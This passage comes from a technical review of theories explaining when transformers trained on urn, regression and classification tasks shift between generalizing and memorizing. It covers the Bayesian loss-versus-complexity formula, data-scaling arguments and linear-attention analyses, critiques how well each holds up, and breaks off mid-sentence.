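We can explain when a model changes strategy without knowing how the network computes either strategy. Park and colleagues fitted the weights of their blends separately for every number of chains and every point in training, which tracks the shift from one rule to another but doesn't explain it. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the separate weights with a single formula, in which a model's preference between memorizing and generalizing depends on how long it has trained, how much memorizing would lower the loss, and how much more complicated the memorizing predictor is.

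### Rational analysis

The formula comes from rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced to study human thought. The researcher specifies a learner's goal, its environment and the limits on its computation, works out the best behaviour possible under them, and compares it with what the learner does. This gives a reason for the behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it. For a neural network, the goal is a low training loss, the environment is the training data, and the limits come from the architecture and the training algorithm.

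Wurgaft and colleagues argue that this method can explain generalization, even though memorizing gives the lowest training loss, if the learner is assumed to favour simple rules before it sees any data. Its best option may then be to use a simple rule with a slightly higher loss until the evidence against that rule is strong enough. They were replying to Raventós and colleagues, who described in-context learning above the diversity threshold as "non-Bayesian" because memorizing gives a lower loss.

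This reply is reasonable but convenient, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits. A rational analysis explains something only if the researcher has independent grounds for the limits. Wurgaft and colleagues base their limits on earlier research on neural networks, which found that loss tends to fall as a power of the amount of training and that networks are biased towards simple functions. With these assumptions in place, they have three numbers left to fit.

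### The odds of memorizing

The account uses Bayes' rule at two levels. Within a prompt, each predictor weighs the possible tasks, as in the urn example. Over the course of training, a second application of the rule weighs the two predictors themselves, with the training data as evidence. Because one inference sits on top of the other, Wurgaft and colleagues call this a hierarchical Bayesian model. Its prediction for the next item is

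$$h = p\,M + (1-p)\,G,$$

where $M$ is the memorizing predictor, $G$ is the generalizing predictor, and $p$ is the posterior probability of $M$ after $N$ steps of training on $D$ tasks.

It is easier to work with the log-odds, $\eta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 when the two predictors are equally probable and positive when memorizing is ahead. Bayes' rule splits them into two parts:

$$\eta = \log\frac{P(\text{data}\mid M)}{P(\text{data}\mid G)} + \log\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}.$$

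The first part is the evidence. A predictor's loss measures how improbable it made the data, so each training sequence shifts the log-odds in proportion to the difference between the two predictors' losses. This difference, $\Delta L = L_G - L_M$, is positive on the training tasks. An ideal learner would count every sequence in full, for a total shift of $N\,\Delta L$ after $N$ sequences. With a difference of 0.01, memorizing would gain 5 units of log-odds after 500 sequences.

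Transformers take far longer than that. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore replace $N$ with a smaller effective number of sequences, $N_{\text{eff}}$, which they derive from the power law of learning. Under this law the average loss after $n$ steps is about

$$L(n) \approx L(\infty) + \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}},$$

where $A$ sets the size of the excess loss and $\alpha$ how fast it shrinks. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, four times as much training halves the excess. They add up the excess over all $N$ steps and divide by the loss of the predictor in question, $L_Q$, which they take to be what an ideal learner would gain from a single sequence:

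$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{L_Q}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{(1-\alpha)\,L_Q}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ includes all factors that don't depend on $N$, such as the effects of batch size and sequence length. Since $1-\alpha$ is less than 1, additional training yields diminishing amounts of evidence. At $\alpha = 0.5$, quadrupling the amount of training only doubles the evidence.

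The sum is the total excess loss the network incurs during training, although Wurgaft and colleagues describe it as the loss reduced by training. Using the total can make sense if a network learns more from sequences it still predicts badly. But it oddly implies that a network whose loss falls faster, with a larger $\alpha$, accumulates evidence more slowly. They fit $\alpha$ to the transformer's predictions rather than measuring it from the loss curve, so the derivation supports the shape of the formula more than the interpretation of $\alpha$.

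The second part of the log-odds is the prior. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same predictions, and the prior probability of a predictor is the combined probability, before training, of all the settings that implement it. Nobody can compute this for a transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues instead assume that simple predictors have higher prior probability, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a predictor $Q$, written $K(Q)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. A standard result in algorithmic information theory relates this length to a probability of about $2^{-K(Q)}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. They soften the penalty with an exponent $\beta$ to allow for what a strategy costs a transformer:

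$$P(Q) \propto 2^{-K(Q)^{\beta}}.$$

Together the two parts give the central formula,

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta},$$

in which the last term is shorthand for $\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$. The exponent applies to each complexity before the subtraction. The sigmoid function then turns the log-odds back into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, and this is the weight of the memorizing predictor in the blend.

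| Symbol | Meaning | Source of its value |
|---|---|---|
| $N$, $D$ | Training steps and number of training tasks | Set by the experimenter |
| $\Delta L(D)$ | Loss that memorizing saves on the training tasks | Computed by running both predictors |
| $K_M$, $K_G$ | Complexity of each predictor | Estimated by compression |
| $\alpha$ | How strongly the returns from training diminish | Fitted |
| $\beta$ | How strongly complexity counts | Fitted |
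| $\gamma$ | How much the loss difference counts | Fitted |

The same trade-off appears in data compression. To send a set of training sequences in as few bits as possible, a person could first describe a predictor and then send only the information it fails to predict. A simple predictor takes few bits to describe but leaves more to send for each sequence, so a complicated one uses fewer bits in total once there are enough sequences. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies this principle to supervised learning and reaches the same switching rule. Carroll and colleagues also found a trade-off between loss and complexity by a different theoretical route, as did Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025) in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*.

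### Measuring loss and complexity

To measure the loss difference, Wurgaft and colleagues run both predictors on sequences from the training tasks. A plain average is unstable because most of the loss comes from a few items early in the sequence, when the predictors have little context. They instead use a median of means, which averages the losses within groups and takes the median of those averages.

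Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given job, but compression gives an upper bound. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues take the Python code that implements it, remove comments and surplus spaces, and add any tables of numbers the code needs, stored as differences between successive entries. They then run four standard compression programs on the code and tables together and keep the smallest result.

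For urns, the generalizing predictor needs only a few lines of code, since it counts balls and adds one to each colour's count. The memorizing predictor also needs a table of every training urn's composition. With 8 colours and 32 bits per number, this table takes about 1,000 bits for 4 urns and more than a million for 4,096, and it hardly compresses because the numbers are random. Increasing the number of tasks $D$ favours generalizing, because the memorizing predictor becomes more complex and the difference in loss shrinks as the two predictors' outputs become more similar.

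These sizes show why the formula needs the exponent $\beta$. Without it, a penalty of a million bits would rule out memorizing for any practical amount of training. With $\beta = 0.2$, for example, a million bits count as about 16 and ten thousand bits as about 6. The complexity term is then ln 2 times the difference between them, or about 6.6, which training can overcome.

### When the switch comes

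Take an invented example with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. One training set has a loss difference of 0.01 and a complexity term of 5. The two predictors are equally probable when $0.01\sqrt{N} = 5$, which gives $N = 250{,}000$ steps. A second training set contains more tasks, so memorizing is more complicated and saves less. If its complexity term is 10 and its loss difference 0.008, the switch comes at $(10/0.008)^2$, or about 1.56 million steps. The weight of the memorizing predictor develops as follows:

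| Training steps | Fewer tasks | More tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| 90,000 | 0.12 | below 0.01 |
| 250,000 | 0.50 | below 0.01 |
| 490,000 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 1,562,500 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2,250,000 | above 0.99 | 0.88 |

The two runs would therefore show a diversity threshold if both were stopped after a million steps, and either would show transience if followed to the end. Doubling the complexity term and reducing the loss difference by a fifth delayed the switch more than sixfold because, with diminishing returns, any change in the evidence required changes the time of the switch by a larger factor.

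The weights also determine individual predictions. For the new urn in the earlier two-urn example, the generalizing predictor gave red a probability of 0.50 and the memorizing predictor gave it 0.33. A blend with a memorizing weight of 0.12 gives 0.48, and one with a weight of 0.88 gives 0.35. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so applying it to a new urn goes beyond the evidence. They name new tasks as an important next step.

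### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained most of their small transformers for 100,000 steps. They varied the number of colours or dimensions, the context length and the width of the MLP layers. For each combination of these settings, they trained 11 models on different numbers of tasks, which gives one map of task diversity against training time.

Each of the 72 maps has its own three fitted numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues chose the values that brought the formula's predictions closest to the transformer's on 80% of a map's cells, and kept the other 20% for testing. The method of Park and colleagues, which fits a separate weight to every cell, would take more than 900 numbers for many of the maps.

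Averaged over the maps, the formula explains 97% of the variance in the transformer's predictions in regression. In classification the agreement is 0.92, and for urns the rank correlation is 0.97. The formula's probability of memorizing also correlates with the measured relative distance at 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings, although the fitting never used that distance.

Some of this success is easy to achieve. Far from the boundary between the two phases, the formula only has to pick the right predictor, and where the two predictors nearly agree, the weight between them hardly matters. The test cells come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them mostly means filling gaps between known results. Predicting runs with more tasks or much longer training would be harder. The match with the relative distance is better evidence, because it concerns the weight itself. It would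 also be hard to get the position and slant of the boundary right by luck across the maps, with only three numbers for each.

Removing any of the three numbers made the fit worse. Without $\beta$, the formula penalizes complexity far more than the transformers do, and without $\alpha$, it predicts memorization much too early. But these ablations compare the formula only with weakened versions of itself, not with a different formula that is equally flexible. For example, a complexity term that grew with the logarithm of $D$ might fit about as well without any reference to program length.

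### The shape of the transition

When the number of tasks is fixed, the log-odds increase linearly with $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the weight of the memorizing predictor should follow an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve in $N^{1-\alpha}$. The change should be more gradual when plotted against $N$. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urns with 8 colours and sequences of 128 balls. They fitted a sigmoid to the relative distance in each run, and the fit was close.

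To get this match, Wurgaft and colleagues let the height at which each curve levels off vary from run to run. The formula doesn't allow this, because the weight on memorizing should eventually reach 1 as long as memorizing has a lower loss. Some of the models levelled off well below 1, most clearly one trained on 256 urns. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for this, and suggest that a constant learning rate may keep a model from settling completely. Gradually lowering the rate helped in some runs but not in others.

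The S-shape bears on their dispute with Raventós and colleagues over the diversity threshold. In regression with 256 or 512 tasks, the transformers moved closer to both predictors during training, but approached the memorizing one faster. Raventós and colleagues tracked only the distance to ridge regression, and by that measure such a model is becoming a better generalizer. The relative distance shows a drift towards memorization in the same run. Both descriptions are correct for the length of the run, and the disagreement is about what would happen if training continued.

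A sigmoid is steepest at its midpoint, so behaviour should change fastest near the boundary, where the two predictors are equally probable. Adding some tasks or training a little longer should matter much more there than elsewhere. To check this, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how sharply the relative distance curve bends, using its second derivative, and report that it bends most at the boundary. This is slightly inaccurate, because a sigmoid's second derivative with respect to the log-odds is zero at the midpoint and largest in magnitude on either side, at weights of about 0.21 and 0.79.

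The more serious problem is that they calculated it from the fitted curves. Any sigmoid bends most around its midpoint, so this check adds little to the finding that sigmoids fit the data. "Rapid" is also relative, since in the invented example with fewer tasks, the weight rises from 0.12 to 0.88 between steps 90,000 and 490,000.

### Program length and the cost to a transformer

The complexity term is the least supported part of the formula. The length of a program depends on the language, and an operation that takes one line of Python may be hard for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues left the PyTorch library out of the compressed bundles because both predictors call the same functions from it. They concede that some of these functions may be less complex for a transformer than others, and they call assuming a simple relation between program length and complexity for the transformer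 a crucial limitation. The exponent $\beta$ can shrink or stretch differences in complexity but can't reverse them, so the formula always counts the predictor with the longer compressed code as more complex.

The estimate was clearly wrong in one group of experiments. When the classification task had few items, each with 16 dimensions, the two predictors had almost the same loss and their compressed programs were about equally long, so the formula gave little reason to prefer either. Yet the transformers clearly memorized, which suggests that storing a few labels is much easier for a transformer than finding a matching item in the prompt and copying its label. To account for this, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the estimated size of the generalizing program by five in the three maps for these experiments. The formula then fit well, though it still gave memorizing too little weight in some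 cells.

The researchers disclose the correction, and it affects only 3 of the 72 maps. But it is a fourth adjustable number in those maps, and they chose it after seeing how the transformers behaved. This kind of freedom makes a rational analysis hard to refute. As a remedy, they propose replacing program length with a measure of how many parameters a network effectively uses to implement a strategy.

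A later experiment suggests that the problem goes beyond classification. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 regression tasks. The sets had the same average and the same spread in every direction, and differed mainly in kurtosis, which reflects how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with those of a bell curve. All three models first approached ridge regression. The model trained on ordinary random tasks began to memorize first, and the one trained on tasks with reduced kurtosis began later. The model whose tasks had no excess kurtosis kept generalizing until the end of training.

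Each memorizing predictor in this experiment has to store 256 vectors of 8 numbers, so their compressed sizes should be similar. The three predictors also had similar errors on new tasks, which suggests that the loss differences were similar. The formula would then predict a switch at about the same time in all three models. Turnbull and Simon didn't fit the formula to their data, so this is an inference, but it is hard to see how program length could explain their result. They propose that a network learns the coarse statistics of its training tasks, such as the average and the spread, before the finer ones. The coarse statistics are enough for generalizing, but memorizing also requires the finer ones. On this view, the number of tasks matters because a larger random sample more closely resembles the distribution it was drawn from.

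### Early training and other strategies

Before training, the evidence term is zero and only the preference for simplicity remains, so the formula, read literally, implies that an untrained network already generalizes almost perfectly. Wurgaft and colleagues point this out and apply the formula only after an initial period of training. To find where that period ends, they measure how closely the best blend of the two predictors can reproduce the transformer's outputs. The mismatch is large at first and soon drops. They apply the formula once the mismatch has fallen to within 20% of its minimum, measured as a share of the range from lowest to highest. For regression they use 10%, because the looser cutoff let in some of the early period. They describe the choice as heuristic.

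Excluding this period is sensible, but it leaves out how the network acquires the generalizing predictor. The formula applies only once the network behaves like one of the two predictors or a mixture of them. It could perhaps cover the earlier stage with a third candidate, which always predicts the average. This candidate is simpler than ridge regression but has a higher loss, so the network should start with it and move away from it as evidence builds up. Wurgaft and colleagues didn't fit such a version.

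Markov chains would be a harder test, because models use at least four rules on them. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the formula to extend to them easily if it also covers the choice between unigram and bigram statistics. A finding by Gibson and colleagues fits this expectation. The time a network takes to switch from the unigram to the bigram version of the generalizing rule doesn't depend on $D$, the number of training chains. The formula would also give a switching time nearly independent of $D$, because neither rule stores any chains.

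With few chains, however, networks skip the bigram version of the generalizing rule and go directly from unigram frequencies to memorizing. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between circuits, in which the one that forms faster wins. The formula weighs strategies by their loss and complexity but has no term for how long a circuit takes to form. An extended version might still predict the winner if simple strategies also form quickly, but this would need testing.

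Because the model compares only two predictors, it gives a reason why a network would prefer the generalizing predictor to the memorizing one for a while, but doesn't show why the network prefers it to the many other rules that fit the training tasks imperfectly. The trade-off between loss and complexity suggests that the network prefers the generalizing predictor because it is both short and accurate, but a comparison with only one alternative can't confirm this.

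### A constant that contains a loss

The derivation has a gap that affects the evidence term. For each predictor $Q$, the evidence is minus the effective number of sequences times the predictor's loss, or $-N_{\text{eff}}\,L_Q$. But the effective number has $L_Q$ in its denominator, so the loss cancels:

$$N_{\text{eff}}\,L_Q = \frac{A\,N^{1-\alpha}}{(1-\alpha)\,L_Q}\,L_Q = \frac{A\,N^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}.$$

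The result is the same for both predictors. Taken literally, the derivation implies that training never produces evidence for memorizing, however long it lasts.

Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this result by using a single constant $\gamma$ for both predictors and for all values of $D$ in a map. Using the same $\gamma$ for both predictors can be justified, because the effective number of sequences should describe how much the network has absorbed from its training, which can't depend on which of two hypotheses a researcher is evaluating. A common reference loss therefore belongs in the denominator. But the loss on the training tasks also changes with the number of tasks, so $\gamma$ should still vary somewhat across a map. The good fits suggest that this variation is small, or that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ compensate for it.

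The formula is therefore better treated as a well-motivated guess than as a consequence of the two assumptions about neural networks. Wurgaft and colleagues take its predictive power as evidence that the abstraction is faithful. Cagnetta and Christensen call it phenomenological, and their own theory, which they offer for urns, has no fitted parameters.

### Weights that ignore the prompt

After training, the formula gives the memorizing predictor the same weight for every prompt. Each predictor's estimate of the task changes as the context grows, but the weights don't. A full application of Bayes' rule would update the weights too, because a long context can show that a sequence comes from none of the training tasks.

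The two-urn example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model gives the memorizing predictor a weight of 0.88, and the prompt contains 50 red and 50 blue balls. This sequence is about 1,500 times as probable if the balls came from an urn of random composition as if they came from urn A or urn B. A learner that used this evidence would cut the memorizing weight to about 0.005 and predict red with a probability very close to one half. Under the formula, the weight stays at 0.88 and the model predicts red with a probability of about 0.32.

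The omission causes little error on training tasks, because the context rarely contradicts the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from those tasks, and the error could be large on new ones. Park and colleagues reported signs that a single trained network retrieves a stored chain when the context is short and relies on unigram frequencies when it is longer.

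Transformers can learn to weigh several kinds of source by the evidence in the prompt. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained them on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains with 64 symbols. They compared each model with a Bayesian predictor that starts with equal weights on the families and updates them after every symbol. Four symbols into a sequence, the loss of their four-layer models exceeded the predictor's by only 0.0052 bits in one run and 0.0025 in the other. But all three families were part of the training data, so updating the weights lowered the training loss. When a model can either memorize or generalize, every training prompt comes from a stored task, so abandoning the memorizing predictor on unfamiliar-looking prompts would not lower the training loss. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a transformer weighs memorizing against generalizing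 in this way.

Several of the researchers behind the formula have since worked on a model in which the prompt does change the balance. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied language models that take on a persona after seeing examples of its answers. They write the log-odds that the model adopts the persona as $b + \gamma k^{1-\alpha}$, where $b$ is the starting preference and $k$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The evidence term has the same form as before, with examples in place of training steps, so each further example again adds less. Here, though, the competing hypotheses are a persona and its absence, and $b$ is a fitted number, whereas the earlier formula derives the preference from training but doesn't update it on the prompt.

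## Mathematical theories: how much data each strategy needs

Researchers must fit three numbers in the log-odds formula to each set of runs before it can predict the switch from generalizing to memorizing. For urns, Cagnetta and Christensen derive the switch without fitting anything. They calculate how many training documents, each a series of T draws from one urn, it takes to learn each predictor. This number depends on how many unknown numbers the predictor contains. The memorizing predictor, a list of D urns, contains about Dm unknown numbers, while the generalizing rule contains about m², regardless of D.

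They call the memorizing predictor "specialised" and find the usual name misleading, because the predictor stores D urns and none of the N documents. To learn the urns, a network has to extract what many documents have in common, which is a kind of generalization.

### The cost of learning a list of urns

An ideal learner knows there are D urns with m colours and starts by considering every composition equally likely. It receives N documents without urn labels, then uses Bayes' rule to predict a new document from one of the same urns. Its excess loss is how much higher its loss is than that of the memorizing predictor, which knows the true compositions.

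Over a whole document, this excess equals the information, in nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), that the document carries about the urns' compositions. Someone with the true list already knows the compositions, so the learner's extra loss comes only from not yet knowing them. The problem is therefore to work out how much N documents reveal about the compositions.

Each composition has m − 1 free numbers, since the shares add up to 1, so the whole list has D(m − 1). The error in each estimate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Shrinking an error by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$ takes $\log\sqrt{N} = \tfrac12\log N$ nats, so N documents reveal about

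$$I(N) \approx \frac{D(m-1)}{2}\,\log N.$$

The slope of $\log N$ is $1/N$, so one more document adds about $D(m-1)/(2N)$. Dividing by its T draws gives the average excess loss per draw:

$$\text{excess} \approx \frac{D(m-1)}{2NT}.$$

This is small only when the total number of draws, NT, is well above Dm. No learner can do better on average over random urns, because the ideal learner makes the best possible use of its documents.

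The same result also follows from counting the draws available for each urn. If documents are long enough to show which ones came from the same urn, which takes on the order of log D draws, the learner can pool them. It then has about NT/D draws from each urn. Estimating an urn from n draws adds about (m − 1)/(2n) to the loss, and substituting NT/D for n gives the same formula. In this sense the memorizing predictor is also an add-one rule, applied to counts accumulated over training instead of counts in the prompt.

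The derivation assumes that the documents contain enough information to determine the urns. If each document had only one draw, the documents would show only the average composition of all the urns. For random urns, three draws per document are enough when D is at most m, and five are enough up to D = m(m + 1)/2. The formula also applies in the limit of large N, so it is unreliable when many urns have not yet appeared in the training data.

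### Why the add-one rule can come first

The ideal learner generalizes before it has seen any training documents, because its best prediction for a new document, based on its prior alone, is exactly the add-one rule. A network starts without that prior and must learn the rule from data, so Cagnetta and Christensen need a second argument to predict when the network will learn it.

They start from how the two predictors depend on the counts. The memorizing predictor raises each urn's shares to the power of the counts, so its dependence is exponential. The add-one rule is linear in the counts, apart from the final rescaling. A network isn't built to treat all colours alike, so it might have to learn an m-by-m table of how much a ball of each colour in the context raises the score of each colour. In the correct table, a red ball raises only the score of red.

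By the same counting of unknowns as before, estimating such a table costs about $m^2/(2NT)$ in excess loss. The number of urns doesn't appear in this expression. Learning the table becomes worthwhile once the cost falls below G, the average loss that the add-one rule saves compared with giving every colour the probability 1/m. This happens at about

$$N_{\text{generalize}} = \frac{m^2}{2TG}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad N_{\text{memorize}} = \frac{Dm}{T}.$$

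When D is above m/(2G), learning the general rule takes less data than learning the list of urns. Any amount of data between these two thresholds is enough to learn the rule but not the list. The upper threshold rises in proportion to D, while the lower one does not change.

The condition D > m/(2G) is a diversity threshold. Above the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in regression, more training favoured generalizing, whereas in the urn theory more urns only delay memorization. A learner with enough capacity and documents always ends up memorizing.

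The argument for the lower end of the window is weaker than the one for the upper end. It describes a learner that fits a linear table, and Cagnetta and Christensen say they have not proved that a transformer behaves like one. The figure of m² also depends on the choice of learner. A learner that assumed from the start that colours are interchangeable would have only one or two numbers to estimate, and it would generalize after far fewer documents. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether m² is the right count for a real network.

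### Thirty-two colours and 512 urns

Cagnetta and Christensen introduce their results with the case of m = 32 colours, D = 512 urns and documents of T = 128 draws. The scale for memorizing is 512 × 32/128 = 128 documents. The gain G is about 0.23 nats, so the scale for generalizing is about 17 documents and the diversity threshold is roughly 70 urns. Since 512 urns is well above this threshold, the model should learn the general rule before it memorizes the urns.

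| Training documents | Documents per urn | Excess from estimating the linear table (nats) | Excess from estimating the urns (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.03 | 0.24 | formula not valid |
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.03 | formula not valid |
| 1,280 | 2.5 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| 12,800 | 25 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |

The table shows how far each predictor's loss is above the best loss possible with that predictor, and these best losses differ. On the training urns, the memorizing predictor's best loss is about 0.13 nats lower. A network trained on 12,800 documents can therefore gain far more by memorizing than it loses through errors in its estimates of the urns.

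The scale of 128 documents gives only the order of magnitude of the switch point. With 128 documents and 512 equally common urns, about 78% of the urns haven't occurred yet, and a model can't memorize an urn that has produced no data. If the formula held that early, the excess would fall below 0.13 nats at around 500 documents, or one per urn. Memorizing becomes worthwhile only when the number of documents is several times the scale, and nearly perfect at about a hundred times the scale.

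### Transformers on the same urns

To test the theory, Cagnetta and Christensen trained single-block transformers on corpora of different sizes. They varied the number of colours, the number of urns and the length of documents, and averaged four runs for each point. For every combination they searched for the best width, batch size, learning rate and training time, so that poor settings wouldn't hide the effect of the data.

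The loss curves on the training urns for different settings coincided when plotted against NT/(Dm), the number of draws per unknown in the list. The remaining excess loss shrank in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it does for the ideal learner. The loss on new urns first fell, then rose steeply as the number of documents passed Dm/T.

The initial fall didn't depend on the number of urns, and its timing matched across settings once the number of documents was divided by m²/G. This is the best evidence for the m² in the argument about the linear table, since a network that assumed interchangeable colours should not show this scaling. But it is only evidence about how the amount of data scales, and another learner with a similar number of unknowns could produce the same pattern.

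A network does worse on new urns when it has trained on fewer urns. With 64 colours and 32 training urns, the transformer's loss on new urns was higher than if it had given every colour the same probability. With 8,192 training urns, its predictions followed those of the generalizing predictor on both training urns and new ones.

Cagnetta and Christensen also compare the transformers with spectral methods, a classical way to recover hidden topics from text. These methods record how often each pair of words occurs together, arrange these frequencies in a matrix, and recover the topics from its main directions (its eigenvectors). For D urns with D below m, the weaker of these directions have a strength of about 1/(Dm) and the sampling noise is about $1/\sqrt{mN}$, so their strength exceeds the noise only when N is above about D²m. Doubling the number of urns therefore quadruples the data a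 spectral method needs, but only doubles what the transformers need.

The transformers evidently use more information from a document than its pair frequencies. But the comparison covers only the dependence on D, because the spectral calculation counts independent pairs of draws instead of whole documents. The comparison also relies on a rough criterion for when a direction can be distinguished from noise.

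### Documents and training steps

The number of documents in a corpus is different from the number of training steps. Cagnetta and Christensen trained on each corpus repeatedly and measured the loss on the training urns at the network's best point. Most of the experiments on transience used new sequences at every step, so the amount of data grew with training time.

In the urn experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, the scale for memorizing is 256 × 8/128 = 16 documents for the run with 8 colours, 256 urns and sequences of 128 balls. A run of 100,000 steps uses at least 100,000 sequences, thousands of times more data than that scale requires, and by then the ideal learner's excess is below 0.0001 nats. Yet the network levelled off well short of full memorization, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap between it and the ideal learner.

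The theory therefore gives the earliest point at which a network could memorize. When the network actually memorizes depends on how training changes the weights, which Cagnetta and Christensen leave for later work. They also limit their claim that transience is inevitable to the case where the corpus grows, and they exclude learners with a constraint on their parameters or training budget.

Urns are also an unusually simple case. Cagnetta and Christensen say the method should extend to Markov chains, but they have derived the scales only for urns.

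### Linear attention and missing directions

For regression, a simplified network allows an even more detailed calculation. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, study a single attention layer without the softmax step that normally turns matches into weights. The layer multiplies each input in the prompt by its target and averages the results. On average, this points in the direction of the hidden vector w. The layer then multiplies it by a learned m-by-m matrix Γ and compares the outcome with the query x:

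$$\hat y \approx x^\top\, \Gamma\, \Big(\frac{m}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} y_i x_i\Big).$$

They leave out the weights that contribute little to the prediction, so the prediction is linear in the remaining weights. Training the layer then amounts to a ridge regression with about m² unknowns, and its solution has an explicit formula.

The calculation takes m to infinity. T and D grow in proportion to m, because a prompt needs about m pairs to reveal a vector with m components, and the training set needs about m vectors to show how tasks vary in every direction. The number of training sequences, N, grows in proportion to m² because Γ has m² entries to learn. Lu and colleagues then use random matrix theory to compute the error on training tasks and on new ones. Some steps of their derivation are heuristic, and they check the results against simulations.

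Their measure of generalization is the error on new tasks minus the error on old ones. When contexts are long and training sequences plentiful, this gap approaches

$$\text{gap} = \begin{cases} \left(1-\dfrac{D}{m}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,\dfrac{N}{mT}\right) & D < m,\\[2mm] 0 & D > m, \end{cases}$$

where $\rho$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. With 100 dimensions, 50 tasks and no noise, the gap is 0.5, half the variance of the targets. It shrinks as the number of tasks rises and disappears at 100.

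The change comes at D = m because fewer than m vectors cannot span all m directions. Fifty vectors, for example, span at most 50 of the 100 directions. The data don't constrain how Γ handles the missing directions, which make up exactly 1 − D/m of the total, but a new task has components in all of them. With limited data and shorter contexts the change is smoother, and for large D the gap shrinks in proportion to m/D.

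For the 8-dimensional regression of Raventós and colleagues, this theory would predict a transition at 8 tasks, far below the threshold of about 16,000 in their full transformers. The predicted scaling agrees much better with their results, since their threshold also grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

The difference probably arises because linear attention can't compute the memorizing predictor, which needs exponentials to pick out one stored vector. Below D = m, the layer adapts to the directions of its training tasks but can't look up individual tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that, for this reason, the theory contains no later switch from generalizing to memorizing as the data increase. It shows how many tasks a network needs before it can generalize at all, but doesn't explain why a network that could memorize 1,000 tasks would fail to do so.

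The theory does predict a different non-monotonic pattern, known as double descent. Without a penalty on large weights, the error on both old and new tasks peaks sharply when the number of training sequences equals the number of weights, about m². At that point the layer can only just fit all its training data, including the noise, and it needs very large weights to do so. A developer could mistake the rise in error on new tasks near that point for the start of memorization, although more data would bring the error down again.

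### When more tasks make things worse

The number of tasks matters less if they are all alike. In Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, the same linear layer trains on vectors that vary more in some directions than in others, and the test tasks may have a different pattern of variation. A covariance matrix C describes each pattern. The error then splits into two parts,

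$$\text{error} = e_0 + \frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C_{\text{test}}\,K\big),$$

where $e_0$ depends on the overall size of the test tasks but not on their direction. The matrix K depends on the training tasks, the context length and the amount of data. It is small in directions where the training tasks varied a lot, and large where they varied little. A test task that lies mostly in a neglected direction therefore has a high error.

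For such a badly matched test, adding training tasks can increase the error. Letey and colleagues also find cases where the best training set doesn't resemble the test. When there are few training tasks, it can help to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks use, because the layer learns those few directions well instead of many badly. The advantage fades as the number of training tasks grows.

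The mismatch measure also predicted errors in a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and feed-forward parts, which is very different from the network in the derivation. Across test distributions, the rank correlation between the measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. A simpler measure, which multiplies the test covariance by the inverse of the training covariance, reached 0.96. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore comes from the basic idea of matching directions, and the finer theory adds a little more.

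In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion for tasks confined to subspaces. Linear attention generalizes to any new task in the combined span of the training subspaces, including regions that contain no training tasks, but fails outside that span. Training on several overlapping subspaces also speeds up learning, because the network first learns the directions they share.

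The covariance of the training tasks can't fully explain how full transformers behave. The prediction of linear attention is essentially linear in the task vector, so its squared error depends only on the averages and covariances of the training tasks. A theory of linear attention would therefore predict the same result for all three of Turnbull and Simon's training sets, but transformers trained on them memorized at very different times or not at all.

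Real tasks are rarely linear either. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) let the target be a nonlinear function of the inner product between the input and the task vector. They compare a network that applies a fixed nonlinear transformation before linear attention with one that learns a nonlinear function after it. The network with the learned function usually generalizes with less training data. The one with the fixed transformation can do better on the training tasks if they are few and the data plentiful, so which strategy a network learns more easily depends partly on its architecture. To recover a component of degree k, the network with the fixed transformation needs a context that grows as $m^k$, while the other needs one that grows only as $m$. These predictions come from the replica method of statistical physics, which is not rigorous, although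 a separate proof covers the context lengths.

### Adding training time

The calculations for linear attention so far mostly describe a network at the end of training. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, follow it through time. Because the prediction is linear in the weights, gradient descent with very small steps becomes a system of linear equations. In suitable coordinates, each combination of weights moves independently. Starting from zero, combination i follows

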